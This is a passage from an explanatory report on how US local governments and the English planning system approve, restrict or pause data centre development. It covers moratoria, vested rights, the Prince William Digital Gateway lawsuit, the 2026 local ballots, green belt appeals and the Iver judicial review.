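| Special permit | A zoning board or elected officials, after a hearing | Argue for refusal or for conditions |
| Rezoning | Elected officials, usually after advice from a planning commission | Argue for refusal and, in some states, force a public vote |
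| Moratorium | Elected officials, sometimes voters | Press for one early enough to cover the project |
| Permanent ban | Elected officials, sometimes voters | Press for one before any developer has legal protection |
| Lawsuit | A court | Show that officials broke the law when they made the decision |

### By-right approval, special permits and rezoning

Objectors have the fewest grounds to challenge a data centre when it is approved by right. In 2016 Prince William County, Virginia, created a Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District, an area where developers could build data centres by right. Potomac Local's *Prince William Supervisors Eye Data Center Overlay End* (2026) quotes Kenny Boddye, a member of the county's elected board, complaining that projects there bypassed the planning department, the planning commission and even the board. Neighbours can object that a building is too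 tall or too close to the boundary, but the developer can usually fix that by changing the design.

Objectors often have a better chance of changing the rules for the next project. Loudoun County, which neighbours Prince William and has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, stopped allowing them by right in many of its industrial districts in 2025, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun BOS approves Phase 2 of data center plan* (2025). Developers there now need a special permit.

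States differ in how freely officials can refuse a special permit. In Virginia, Prince William Board of County Supervisors' *Res. No. 26-188* (2026) calls the permit "a legislative approval", so the board can consider the public interest broadly, much as it would when making a law. In many other states, the board acts more like a court and has to apply the criteria in the zoning code to the evidence. In those states, a noise study that shows a breach of the criteria helps objectors more than a petition with thousands of signatures.

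Officials have the most freedom to refuse a project when it needs a rezoning, because the developer is asking them to change the law. They have almost as much freedom to approve the rezoning. Courts give significant deference to a local government's judgement of a project's merits, according to *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), a note by the law firm Williams Mullen. Residents who lose the vote therefore tend to sue over procedure, for example because the notice was late or documents were missing. In Virginia, they must sue over notice within 30 days of the decision. If they win, the court voids the approval, but officials can usually vote again after correcting the procedure.

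### Moratoria and vested rights

Charlotte, North Carolina, began a moratorium on new data centres on 8 June 2026. According to the city's *Frequently Asked Questions*, developers who had already submitted complete applications or received approval can still build.

The details of a moratorium determine how easily a developer can avoid it. A draft moratorium from the City of Savannah, Georgia, would cover data centres of 10 MW or more. It would also forbid converting warehouses of 200,000 square feet or more, so a developer could not fill an existing warehouse of that size with servers. The draft sets criteria for exceptions, and the moratorium would end automatically.

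Whether a moratorium covers a site can depend on city boundaries. In August 2026, Mercer County, Kentucky, adopted a one-year moratorium that applied only to land outside the county's cities. The small city of Burgin was considering annexing land for a possible data centre, and annexation would exempt that land from the moratorium, according to WKMS's *A Kentucky county passes a data center moratorium* (2026).

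The main limit on a moratorium is the developer's vested rights, which protect a project from rules adopted after it has reached a certain stage. The protection exists because a company may have spent millions of dollars relying on the old rules. States differ on when it begins, so a moratorium could stop a project in one state but not in another. In Washington State, a complete building permit application is generally enough. In Virginia, the developer must have received a significant official act allowing the specific project, then relied on it in good faith and taken on substantial expense. In many other states, the developer needs a building permit and must also have spent heavily or started construction.

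Buying land does not usually guarantee that a developer can build a data centre on it. In Urbana, Ohio, a company called Thor bought about 230 acres for a possible data centre campus, including nearly 100 acres less than two weeks before the city council's final vote to remove data centres from the uses permitted by its zoning code. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council reverses data center zoning change* reports that the effect on the project was unclear.

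A moratorium can miss the projects that residents are most worried about, as happened in Birmingham, Alabama. Public concern grew after the nearby city of Bessemer rezoned 700 acres of forest for a 4.5-million-square-foot data centre campus, according to Bloomberg Government's *Birmingham Vote on Data Center Pause Highlights Search for Rules*. On 3 March 2026, Birmingham's council voted unanimously for a 180-day moratorium on new or expanding sites of 20 MW or more. Bowser reported in *The Birmingham Times* that city leaders stressed this was not a ban.

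The two pending projects that the moratorium let continue were an expansion by the data centre company DC Blox and an "AI Factory" by Nebius, an AI cloud company. Miklian suggests that results like this occur because a permit application gives residents something definite to organise against, but may also exempt the project from a moratorium that covers only new applications.

Birmingham's council chose to write an exemption for the two projects into its moratorium, so the exemption doesn't prove that either had a vested right. Some local governments choose not to exempt any projects. In July 2025 the fiscal court of Oldham County, Kentucky (its elected governing body), voted 4–2 for a 150-day moratorium that halted all data centre projects, including the large one that neighbours had been fighting, according to WEKU (2025).

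Birmingham adopted permanent rules on 9 June, well before the 180 days ended. They set 20 requirements for the largest sites, on matters such as water use, noise, distance from neighbours and on-site power generation, according to Yellowhammer News' *Birmingham adopts strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate*. Residents filled the council chamber and overflow rooms. Most who spoke wanted further changes, and they objected to the removal of a requirement for a special exception, a permit granted case by case (Alabama Political Reporter, 2026). Their objection makes sense even if the 20 requirements are strict, because without that permit a developer that meets them all may not face a hearing about its particular site.

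A council also has to decide how much warning to give. When Prince William County began reconsidering its by-right district in March 2026, the law firm Venable told developers to "act now" to protect their rights (*Prince William County Moves to Eliminate By-Right Data Center Development*, 2026). A slow public process gives residents and companies time to comment, but it also gives developers time to file applications under the old rules. In Boise, Idaho, by contrast, the mayor proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers" on 6 November 2026, and the council approved it four days later with immediate effect. The city had no applications for such sites, so no pending project could claim protection.

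### The Prince William Digital Gateway

The Digital Gateway was a plan for as many as 37 data centres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, in a largely rural part of Prince William County. The land was zoned for agriculture, so the plan needed a rezoning. The county approved the rezoning after a 27-hour meeting, but residents defeated it in court because of mistakes in the newspaper advertisements for that meeting.

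The county board began in July 2021 by proposing to change its comprehensive plan, the policy document that guides later zoning decisions. It adopted the change in November 2022. Residents sued, arguing among other things that the law required board members to "listen to and consider" what people said at the hearing. The Court of Appeals of Virginia rejected that argument.

The appeal court's later judgment, *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County v. Oak Valley* (Raphael, 2026), describes the three rezonings that followed, which together covered 1,760 acres and allowed 22.2 million square feet of buildings. The developers, Compass Datacenters and QTS, which is owned by the investment company Blackstone, offered "proffers", written promises that become part of a Virginia rezoning. One limited noise at the edge of residential land to 60 decibels by day and 55 at night, except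 from construction and from emergency generators during power cuts.

In July 2023, the Prince William County board voted 5–3 against suspending most land-use decisions between that November's elections and January, when new members would take office (Massimo, 2023, *Prince William County Board Defeats Measure to Pause Land-Use Projects*). The board then scheduled the Digital Gateway hearing for 12 December.

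State law required two newspaper advertisements at least six days apart, and the county's ordinance required the second to appear at least five days before the hearing. The county planned to advertise in *The Washington Post* on 28 November and 5 December. Its clerk emailed the advertisement on 20 November, and the newspaper asked for confirmation by 3 p.m. the next day. The clerk did not reply, so the first advertisement did not run.

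The county kept the hearing date and advertised on 2, 5 and 9 December instead. The first two advertisements were only three days apart. The third came a week after the first but only three days before the hearing, so no pair of dates met both rules. The county also advertised that people could examine the proposed ordinances at the clerk's office, but did not make them available until 7 December.

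Board members knew about the problem before they voted. A lawyer for residents had written the day before to threaten legal action, and one member, Robert Weir, proposed postponing the hearing until the county had given proper notice. The board rejected this 5–3. The planning commission and county staff had recommended refusing all three rezonings. After more than 17 hours of public comment, a motion to refuse them failed on a 4–4 tie, and a motion to approve them passed 4–3 with one abstention. The developers had changed their proffers during the night, and staff told the board they had not been able to check the new versions thoroughly.

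Two groups of residents sued within the 30 days. A judge dismissed the first case in October 2024 after finding that the newspaper was to blame for the missing advertisement, because state law excuses a county in that situation. In the second case, Judge Kimberly Irving heard five days of evidence in June 2025, found the county at fault because its clerk had not replied, and declared all three rezonings void in August.

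On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeals agreed with Irving. The county argued that an exception for people who already know about a hearing applied because some of the residents suing had spoken at the hearing. The court disagreed because that exception covers letters to individual neighbours, not newspaper advertisements, which protect the whole community's chance to take part. The residents also had to show that the project would harm them in particular, and the court found that at least one had done so for each rezoning, through effects such as noise, traffic, damage to views and lower property values.

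A board that still wanted the Digital Gateway could have advertised properly and voted again, because the court did not rule on the project's merits. The county and Compass dropped out of the appeals in April. QTS continued alone to the Virginia Supreme Court, then withdrew on 2 July and ended the project, according to Potomac Local (2026). Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026) reports that the company pointed to $5 billion of investment in central Virginia.

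Opponents elsewhere have reason to be cautious about copying this lawsuit. Virginia has since removed the six-day rule, and the advertisements of 2 and 5 December would probably have been early enough under the revised law. The missing documents could still have invalidated the vote. But a county that reads the judgment can avoid both mistakes, and residents would then need a majority on the board to block a project.

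Prince William's board became less willing to approve large campuses. It voted 8–0 against a plan change for another site of nearly 2,000 acres, the Dulles South Innovation Center, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*.

On 22 September 2026 the board also cut back its by-right district. Prince William County's *Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District* (2026) explains that the district can never expand, and that new data centres outside it need a special permit. Land already in the district can stay if it meets one of five tests. Under one test, developers had until 21 December, 90 days after the vote, to get certain pending plans and applications accepted for review. The planning commission had recommended 120 days and a 500-foot gap between data centres using this test and existing homes and schools. The county wanted to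 avoid leaving many existing sites in breach of the new zoning, so some by-right building will continue.

### Refusing a moratorium in Aurora

The city council of Aurora, Colorado, repeatedly refused a moratorium before adopting one. In August 2026 it rejected a six-month version by 6–5, with the mayor casting the deciding vote, according to Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six-month data center ban*. It then voted 7–4 to write new rules while applications continued. The rules would forbid evaporative cooling and require operators to reduce the effects on nearby homes, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora City Council rejects data center moratorium, approves new rules, water regs*.

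A council can reasonably prefer this approach because new rules address the problems directly and companies with acceptable designs don't have to wait. But a developer may gain protection under the old rules while the city is still writing the new ones.

Residents shouted "shame" when Aurora's city council again rejected a moratorium on data centres in October (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of ‘shame’*). Another attempt failed in November, the week after the national elections, though a proposal to ban tax incentives for data centres advanced (Harford, 2026, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*). Two weeks later, the council passed a moratorium that lasts until September 2027 (Sentinel Colorado, 2026, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*).

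Microsoft is going ahead with a data centre in Aurora despite the city's moratorium. Another developer, Vantage Data Centers, abandoned its proposed site because of concerns about nearby neighbourhoods, according to Harford (2026) in *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations*.

Other councils have been just as divided over how long a moratorium should last. In Memphis, Tennessee, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie, and the council then passed a 135-day one by 7–5.

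### Permanent bans

In June 2026, before receiving a proposal for a data centre, the fiscal court of Woodford County, Kentucky, voted unanimously to have the county attorney draft a ban for land outside the cities, according to WEKU's *Woodford County takes steps to prohibit data center development* (2026). The county had brought in the city councils of Versailles and Midway by the time it approved the ban on 8 September, so the ban applied across the county, LEX 18 reported. Including the cities avoided the gap that Burgin's annexation plan exposed in Mercer County.

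James Kay, the county's elected head, said officials wanted to "get ahead of it" because the vast majority of people opposed data centres, and because they wanted to protect farmland. These are reasons to keep data centres out altogether, since quieter fans or a lower limit on water use would not have satisfied either concern.

Few local governments have banned data centres permanently. News From The States cites a National League of Cities tracker that lists only a dozen with new permanent bans in 2026. A moratorium is easier to defend in court than a ban because it is temporary and its stated purpose is to allow time to write better rules. Bans are legally riskier in some states, such as Pennsylvania, where courts generally expect each municipality to allow every lawful type of land use somewhere in its area.

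A size limit can have much the same effect as a ban. Groton, Connecticut, first adopted a one-year moratorium on data centres larger than 5,000 square feet, then banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*. A typical data centre building is 250,000 square feet, 20 times Groton's limit, so the town still allows a small server building but no hyperscale campus.

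A "permanent" ban has no end date, but a later council or fiscal court can repeal it, and in most cases the state can override it.

### The ballots of 3 November 2026

In some states, residents can collect signatures to put a new local law on the ballot or to challenge one that officials have passed. Officials can also call a public vote. Voters can usually overturn a rezoning, because it changes the law, but generally not a building permit, which staff issue by applying existing law. A by-right project may therefore go ahead without a council vote or a referendum.

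The 42 questions that Miklian counted on 3 November 2026 were in 39 places. Wilmington, Ohio, had four, each on a separate rezoning.

| Type of question | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding bans, moratoria or conditions on developers | 26 | All passed |
| Binding permissions or project arrangements | 6 | All failed |
| Advisory support for restrictions | 3 | All passed |
| Advisory support for development | 7 | All failed |

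The share of voters on the restrictive side ranged from 60.1% to 88.3%, with a median of 77.2%. It was high in both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning places. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77.0% of the two-party vote in 2024, 79.7% took the restrictive side. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7%, 82.4% did.

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections, counted at least 50 local measures in 13 states during 2026, with 41 scheduled for 3 November. Its total differs slightly from Miklian's, mainly because it covers the whole year rather than one day. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters had decided 47 of the measures by the day after the election, and that 46 results favoured tighter controls.

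*Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026), an article about the November results, reports a single victory for supporters of data centres, in North Dakota. This is probably the exception in Ballotpedia's count, so the different periods may not explain it. If the vote took place on 3 November, Miklian either missed it or did not count it as a question specifically about data centres. "All 42" is therefore best read as all the questions that Miklian identified, which may not be every question that day. Adding this loss would still leave the restrictive side with 42 wins out of 43.

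Rasmussen's November poll, in which 57% of voters opposed a local data centre, is a better guide to national opinion than the ballots' median of 77.2% for restrictions. Campaigners are more likely to collect signatures where a project has already angered people and they expect to win. In Ohio, where 21 municipalities had measures, a group called Conserve Ohio worked with leaders in many of them to draft the wording. But the ballots are better evidence that opponents will turn up and vote, and most of the measures had legal force.

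Some councils acted soon after the election. On 9 November, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium until 30 June 2027. Boise's moratorium followed a day later. Neither decision can be confidently attributed to the ballots, and Edmond was already restricting data centres before the election.

### When a state steps in

Local governments get most of their powers from their state, so a state can restrict data centres statewide or stop local governments from restricting them.

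New York became the first state with a statewide moratorium of any kind on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order pauses discretionary environmental permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation for data centres that can use 50 MW or more, which is narrower than a ban on construction. The pause lasts until another state department finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Hochul expects the study to take about a year, and news reports such as King's *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) describe the order as a one-year moratorium.

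The order exempts projects whose permit applications the state had already deemed complete, as well as sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year* says the order does not cover local permits. A town can still approve a rezoning for a 100 MW site, but the developer can't build if the site also needs one of the paused state permits. A site with dozens of diesel generators will often need one for its air pollution.

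The order could affect a lot of proposed capacity. As of May 2026, data centres had asked to connect nearly 12 GW to New York's grid, with more than 8 GW of that requested in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. Many of the requests may be speculative, as they are elsewhere.

On 4 June, both houses of New York's legislature passed a bill with a lower threshold than the order's. It would impose a one-year moratorium on permits for data centres expected to draw more than 20 MW, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. The bill would cover a 30 MW site, which the order does not. When Hochul signed the order, the Rockland County Business Journal expected her to veto the bill.

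Maine nearly acted first. Its legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project planned for a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Birmingham also faced the problem of what to do about a project already under way.

States can also take decisions away from local governments through preemption. West Virginia's House Bill 2014, passed in 2025, prevents counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise and other land-use rules to data centres that the state has certified as "high impact". Residents near these sites can't rely on a local moratorium, even if they ask for one early, and have to persuade state officials instead.

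Supporters of preemption, which lets states override local decisions, argue that a data centre may benefit a whole state while its neighbours bear most of the nuisance, so a local vote could block a project that would benefit most residents of the state. But people elsewhere can also bear costs through their electricity bills, and a state government that wants the investment may give too little weight to noise or water use in one town. Legislators are considering many changes to the balance between state and local power. Miklian counts 438 state bills on data centres, nearly all with activity in 2025 or 2026, but that total includes bills on other subjects and many that will never pass.

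The federal government has mostly tried to speed up its own decisions on data centres. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to issue federal permits for large data centres faster and make federal land available for them. The order did not override local zoning on private land. In a December 2025 order, Trump called for a federal law to override state regulation of AI, but he excluded state rules on data centre infrastructure from that proposal, apart from general permitting reforms.

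## How England decides, from the council to ministers and the courts

English ministers can take over any planning application, whereas West Virginia had to pass a special law to take data centre decisions away from its counties. Since late 2024, ministers have approved several large data centres that councils had refused. Residents can comment on every scheme, but a council can't lawfully refuse one just because most residents object.

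### From the application to the committee vote

The developer applies to the local council, which publicises the plans, takes comments for at least 21 days and consults bodies such as the Environment Agency. Planning officers then write a report that recommends approval or refusal. Officers decide most small applications themselves, but a planning committee of elected councillors usually votes on large data centres. Objectors often get only about three minutes to speak before the vote.

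The council has 13 weeks to decide a major application, or 16 if the scheme needs an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a formal study of its likely significant effects on the environment. Large schemes often take longer because the developer agrees to wait.

Councillors must follow the local development plan unless "material considerations" justify departing from it. A material consideration is anything relevant to how land should be used in the public interest, such as noise at night, traffic, air pollution, flooding, lost habitat or harm to the landscape. A fall in the value of a neighbour's house, the loss of a private view and dislike of the company don't count. In Prince William County, by contrast, lower property values helped residents show they had the right to sue.

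Electricity bills, a leading worry in American polls, are also hard to use as an objection. It is difficult to show how much one data centre adds to bills across the country, and energy prices are mainly a matter for ministers and the regulator.

A council's planning committee has to give planning reasons for refusing a data centre. If 3,000 people objected and nearly all of them wrote about house prices or the dangers of AI, councillors would have almost nothing they could use to refuse it. One objector's noise survey showing that the fans would disturb people sleeping nearby could give them a much better reason. The other letters might still influence councillors who want to be re-elected, and the committee can vote against its officers' advice. But if it refuses the scheme and can't support its reasons with evidence on appeal, the council may have to pay the developer's costs.

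Objections more often change the terms of an approval. In October 2026 Buckinghamshire Council approved an Amazon data centre near the M25, London's orbital motorway, despite fears about air quality. The site covers 18 acres and has 27 backup generators. Amazon will pay £600,000 to offset the pollution, according to Udinmwen's *Amazon gets green light to build huge tech hub near M25* (2026). At Cambois, near Blyth, staff shifts will avoid peak traffic, according to Jones Day's *Data centres one of the winners as the English planning system adapts* (2025).

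### Appeals and ministers

If the council refuses permission or misses its deadline, the developer can appeal. A planning inspector from a national agency considers the case afresh, sometimes at a public inquiry where barristers question witnesses. Neighbours cannot appeal when a council approves a scheme. They can only go to court, where a judge considers whether the decision was lawful, not whether the data centre is a good idea.

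Ministers can "call in" an application before the council decides it, or "recover" an appeal that an inspector would otherwise decide. Either way, an inspector normally holds an inquiry and makes a recommendation, which the minister can reject.

FTB Chambers' *Third Green Belt Hyperscale Data Centre Approved by Secretary of State* describes three recovered appeals that ministers allowed between December 2024 and July 2025. Two were in Iver, a Buckinghamshire village west of London, and the other was in Abbots Langley, Hertfordshire. In June 2026 ministers allowed another, for a 107 MW data centre at Manor Farm in Slough. The six-week period for challenging that decision in court ended in July, according to *Planning consent secured for 107MW data centre*, an announcement by the developer, Tritax Big Box.

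Four approvals are too few to show that ministers will always side with the developer, and in 2023 a minister in the previous government dismissed an appeal for a larger scheme in Iver. But a council thinking of refusing a data centre now has to consider that it may lose, and that the minister will then set the conditions.

That may help to explain what happened in Potters Bar, where the data centre that Peeroo and Wolf studied is on green belt land. Jones Day calls Hertsmere Borough Council's approval especially notable because the council accepted a green belt data centre instead of leaving the developer to appeal. The council also secured £2 million from the developer for local bus services. Residents who opposed the scheme could not appeal against the approval. Many people told Peeroo and Wolf that residents' views counted for little. Some of them may have taken the approval as proof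 that nobody had listened, although the council could have considered every objection and still approved the scheme.

The government sometimes decides an application instead of the council. In September 2026 it took over the decision on a £9.5 billion data centre proposed for Quest Pit at Stewartby, Bedfordshire, where people feared for the wildlife, according to *Fears for local wildlife as £9.5bn Stewartby data centre bypasses local council* (Hutchinson, 2026).

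### Why an English council can't adopt a moratorium

Boise's council paused applications for very large data centres four days after the mayor proposed a pause. An English council has no power to do this, because it has to consider every valid application. If it did not decide an application within the 13 or 16 weeks allowed, the developer could appeal. An inspector or minister would then decide, so the main effect of the delay would be that the council lost its vote on the application.

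If a council announced that it would refuse every data centre, a court would probably find that it had unlawfully closed its mind to the merits of each case. A council can write a stricter local plan, but that usually takes years, an inspector has to approve the plan, and national policy limits what it can contain. Clark and colleagues report that English councils must now give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres when they set local policies and when they decide applications.

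People who want a pause in England therefore have to ask ministers for one. Global Action Plan, an environmental charity, is petitioning for a moratorium until the government works out how many data centres the country needs. In August 2026 the Green Party called on ministers to "put the brakes" on new ones. The government replied that there should be no "blank cheque for Big Tech" and that developers must plan to use clean power (Hegarty, 2026, *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party's call*). The government's main response to local opposition so far has been the voluntary Data Centre Covenant.

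### Green belt harm and the need for data centres

Green belt policy gives objectors near London one of their best arguments. Its main purpose is to stop towns from spreading and merging. Most new building in the green belt counts as "inappropriate", and a developer can get permission for it only in "very special circumstances". This means the benefits must clearly outweigh the harm to the green belt and any other harm.

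In December 2024 the government made an exception for "grey belt", which is green belt land that does not contribute strongly to checking the sprawl of large built-up areas, keeping towns apart or protecting the setting of historic towns. Building on it is not considered inappropriate if there is an unmet need, the location is sustainable and the rest of the area's green belt still serves its purposes, so the developer doesn't have to show very special circumstances.

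The change has made a large difference for housing. *Green light for grey belt* (Jowett, 2026) reports that inspectors have allowed almost four in five residential appeals on grey belt land since December 2024. The success rate for data centres may be higher or lower, because the argument about need is different.

Cloud companies want some of their data centres close together, so that one can take over quickly if another fails. The Slough area has one of these clusters. In the appeal that ministers decided in July 2025, nobody disputed an estimate that the area needed about 2,486 MW of new capacity between 2024 and 2029. A 90 MW data centre would supply less than 4% of that, so the same need can support one application after another. Each new site takes a little more of the green belt, but an inspector considering a single field can easily conclude that its loss is small.

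A proposal at Junction 24 of the M25, near Potters Bar, will test how far this argument goes. The developer, Orbital, wants to build on farmland partly in the London borough of Enfield and partly in Hertsmere. The scheme appears to be about 600 MW, nearly seven times the size of the data centre in the July 2025 appeal. A government-appointed inspector had recently asked Enfield's council to protect the site from development, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Huge data centre being planned on Enfield's Green Belt* (2026). A report on the scheme's environmental impact, released in November, made Orbital's plans clearer (Enfield Dispatch's *Environmental impact of proposed Green Belt data centre in Enfield revealed* (2026)).

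The inspector's request helps objectors because it is recent, independent and about this land. Objectors would find it harder to use against a developer who argued that the national need had grown since. If Orbital applied in the ordinary way, both councils would have to approve the parts in their own areas. A scheme of this size could probably also go straight to ministers, under the national procedure described below.

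### The Iver case

The July 2025 appeal was about Woodlands Park, a 22-hectare former landfill site in Iver. The dispute over the scheme is England's best-known data centre dispute because the government approved it and then admitted it had made a mistake.

Two companies, Greystoke Land and Altrad UK, first proposed three buildings with 163,000 square metres of floor space and 147 MW of power. Buckinghamshire Council refused permission, and the minister dismissed the companies' appeal in October 2023. In March 2024 they applied again, for two buildings with 72,000 square metres and 90 MW. The council refused that too. Ministers took over the decision on the second appeal in October 2024, and an inspector held a public inquiry that December. The government published its grey belt policy on the second day of the inquiry.

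*Appeal made by Greystoke Land and Altrad UK Limited* (2025), the decision letter from the housing ministry (MHCLG), shows that the scheme was a recovered appeal, although campaigners and some lawyers have written that ministers "called in" the scheme. The difference matters because the council had already voted to refuse the scheme, and the minister overruled that refusal.

The inspector recommended approval but did not think the site was grey belt. He found that it contributed strongly to stopping sprawl and that a data centre there would look out of place. Matthew Pennycook, the housing minister, decided the case on behalf of Angela Rayner, then the Secretary of State. Pennycook concluded that the site was grey belt, because there were already houses to the south and an electricity substation to the north, and the M25 and the River Colne would help to contain the development. This classification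 changed how much the harm to the site counted.

| Factor in the July 2025 decision | Weight | For or against |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect jobs | Substantial | For |
| Need for data centres | Significant | For |
| Lack of other sites | Significant | For |
| Economic investment | Significant | For |
| Training, climate measures and biodiversity | Moderate (each) | For |
| Temporary jobs | Limited | For |
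| Harm to the landscape and views | Significant | Against |
| Harm to the openness of the green belt | None | – |

Both the inspector and the minister thought that the data centre would moderately harm the openness of the green belt. But once the minister had decided that the development was not "inappropriate", under national policy he had to give that harm no weight, leaving only one factor against the development. Jobs received the most weight of any benefit, even though data centres employ few people for their size.

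The minister also treated climate as a point in the scheme's favour, because the developers had promised solar panels, heat pumps and a good environmental rating for the buildings. The letter contains no estimate of the computers' electricity use or the resulting emissions.

### The "serious logical error"

In August 2025 Global Action Plan and Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology, challenged the decision in the High Court. They argued that the government should have required an environmental impact assessment (EIA).

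A data centre doesn't automatically need an environmental impact assessment. Officials first "screen" the project, which means deciding whether it is likely to have significant effects on the environment. They can take account of measures that would reduce those effects. For example, if a barrier would bring the noise down to an acceptable level, they can rule out a significant noise effect, but this only makes sense if the developer has to build the barrier.

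At Iver, the Planning Inspectorate screened the scheme and decided it didn't need an EIA. It relied partly on the developers' energy and sustainability statements, in which they promised to join the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, an industry agreement covering the use of low-carbon energy. But the minister granted permission without securing some of the promised measures through conditions or a legal agreement, so the developers could have built the data centre without carrying them out.

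The government at first defended the decision by arguing that the council could secure the missing measures later, because the permission was in outline and the developers still needed approval for "reserved matters" such as the buildings' layout and appearance. After the Supreme Court ruled in another case, *CG Fry*, the government no longer thought the measures could be left until then. On 19 January 2026 its lawyers wrote that there had been a "serious logical error" and that the court should quash the permission, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over “serious logical error” in data centre approval*.

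The government admitted only that its reasons for not requiring an EIA were inadequate. *Government admits to "serious error" as permission granted for legal case* (2026), by Leigh Day, the law firm that represented the campaigners, overstates this as an admission that the scheme needed an EIA. The government also did not concede that anyone had to assess the emissions from running the computers, which would probably be the largest part of the data centre's effect on the climate.

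Greystoke still opposed the claim at a hearing on 22 January, but the judge allowed the case to proceed on all grounds. In April Greystoke accepted that the environmental measures had to be binding through a contract with the council (Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026)).

It is unclear whether the court quashed the permission. In January the law firm Gowling WLG expected it to do so with all parties' agreement. The minister would then have had to decide the appeal again, and Gowling WLG thought a refusal almost certain because the scheme would probably need an EIA. But neither campaign group's April announcement mentions the permission being quashed. A binding contract would fix the error the government had admitted, so the project may have survived without an EIA.

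Global Action Plan wrote in April that Greystoke was still trying to build the data centre and that residents still faced having it imposed on them. Leigh Tugwood, who co-chairs the Iver Heath Residents' Association, said that holding developers to their word "should be the bare minimum". The campaigners won something useful, a promise about renewable energy that the council can enforce, but the contract didn't address many residents' objection to having a data centre there at all.

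### What a court can change

Objectors usually have six weeks to challenge a planning decision in court. They use statutory review if a minister made the decision, as at Iver, and judicial review if a council did. In both, a judge first decides whether the claim is arguable. If it is, the claimants have to show at a full hearing that the decision-maker made a legal mistake, such as ignoring a material consideration or misreading a policy. They can't win by showing that a minister gave too much weight to jobs, because how much weight to give them is a matter of planning judgement.

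If the claimants win, the court normally quashes the permission, and the council or minister has to decide again. The new decision can be the same as the old one, as in Virginia. In environmental cases, court rules usually limit what claimants pay towards the other side's costs to £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for a group. Claimants also have to pay their own lawyers.

Foxglove is preparing another case, against Central Bedfordshire Council's approval of a data centre at Houghton Regis. It argues that the council failed to properly assess the data centre's potential greenhouse gas emissions and should not have given permission without an environmental impact assessment, according to Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026).

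A ruling in this case could matter more than the outcome at Iver, where the government conceded before any judge had decided how far officials must consider the emissions from a data centre's electricity use. If a court ruled that they must consider these emissions when screening, many more large schemes would probably need an EIA. If it ruled for the council, developers could continue to avoid an EIA as long as they made their environmental promises binding. Foxglove wants the government to require an EIA for every new data centre. Scottish ministers have already announced this requirement for data centres above 50 MW.

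An EIA gives residents better information before the council votes and makes it harder for councillors to ignore an effect they would prefer not to discuss. It does not give anyone a right to stop a project, and a council can approve a data centre even if the assessment shows that it will cause high emissions.

### AI Growth Zones

The government also tries to influence where the largest data centres go. It has designated five AI Growth Zones across the UK, in places that can support data centres above 500 MW. Data centres there will get faster grid connections and lower energy bills, according to Clark and colleagues.

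A developer building in a zone still needs planning permission. Residents can object, but they would struggle to persuade an inspector that a site is unsuitable in principle when ministers have already chosen the area for data centres. The zones could help people elsewhere if they attract projects that would otherwise have gone to the green belt. That is less likely for companies that need to be close to the existing cluster around Slough.

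### The national infrastructure route

Until January 2026, a developer had to apply to the local council, whatever the size of the data centre. On 8 January the government made regulations that opened a second route, already used in England for projects such as major roads and power stations. A developer can now ask the Secretary of State for a direction under section 35 of the Planning Act 2008. If the Secretary of State agrees that the project is nationally significant, ministers will decide the application instead of the council.

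The developer then applies for a development consent order. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, this combines planning permission, changes to highways and the compulsory purchase of land in one application. Examiners from the Planning Inspectorate spend up to six months considering the application, then make a recommendation to the minister.

Developers have started to use the route. Ministers issued directions for a campus in Dartford, Kent, in July 2026 (MHCLG's *Data Centre Campus, New Barn Road, Dartford* (2026)) and for one in Norfolk on 4 December (MHCLG's *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk* (2026)). A direction changes who decides on a data centre but doesn't approve it.

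On 28 October 2026 the government published a draft National Policy Statement, the document that will guide these decisions (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026)). It would set the threshold for the national route at 100 MW, counting only the power of the computers (EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026)). At the efficiency the Covenant asks for, a data centre with 100 MW of computers would draw up to 130 MW in total. At 90 MW, the scheme at Iver would have stayed with the council. The route would still be optional for bigger projects, because the statement covers developers who request a direction.

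The draft also contains a presumption of development consent, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of the draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). The minister would presume that a qualifying data centre should go ahead, and objectors would have to show why it should not. The ordinary planning system has a presumption against inappropriate building in the green belt. How the two presumptions fit together could decide whether a proposal like the one at Junction 24 succeeds.

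The Planning Act reinforces the presumption. Once a National Policy Statement is final, the minister must normally follow it unless a project's harm would outweigh its benefits. The minister can also disregard objections that are really about the policy itself, so an argument that Britain doesn't need more data centres would probably fail, even with good evidence.

| | Application to the council | National route |
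|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The council, unless ministers or an inspector take over | A minister |
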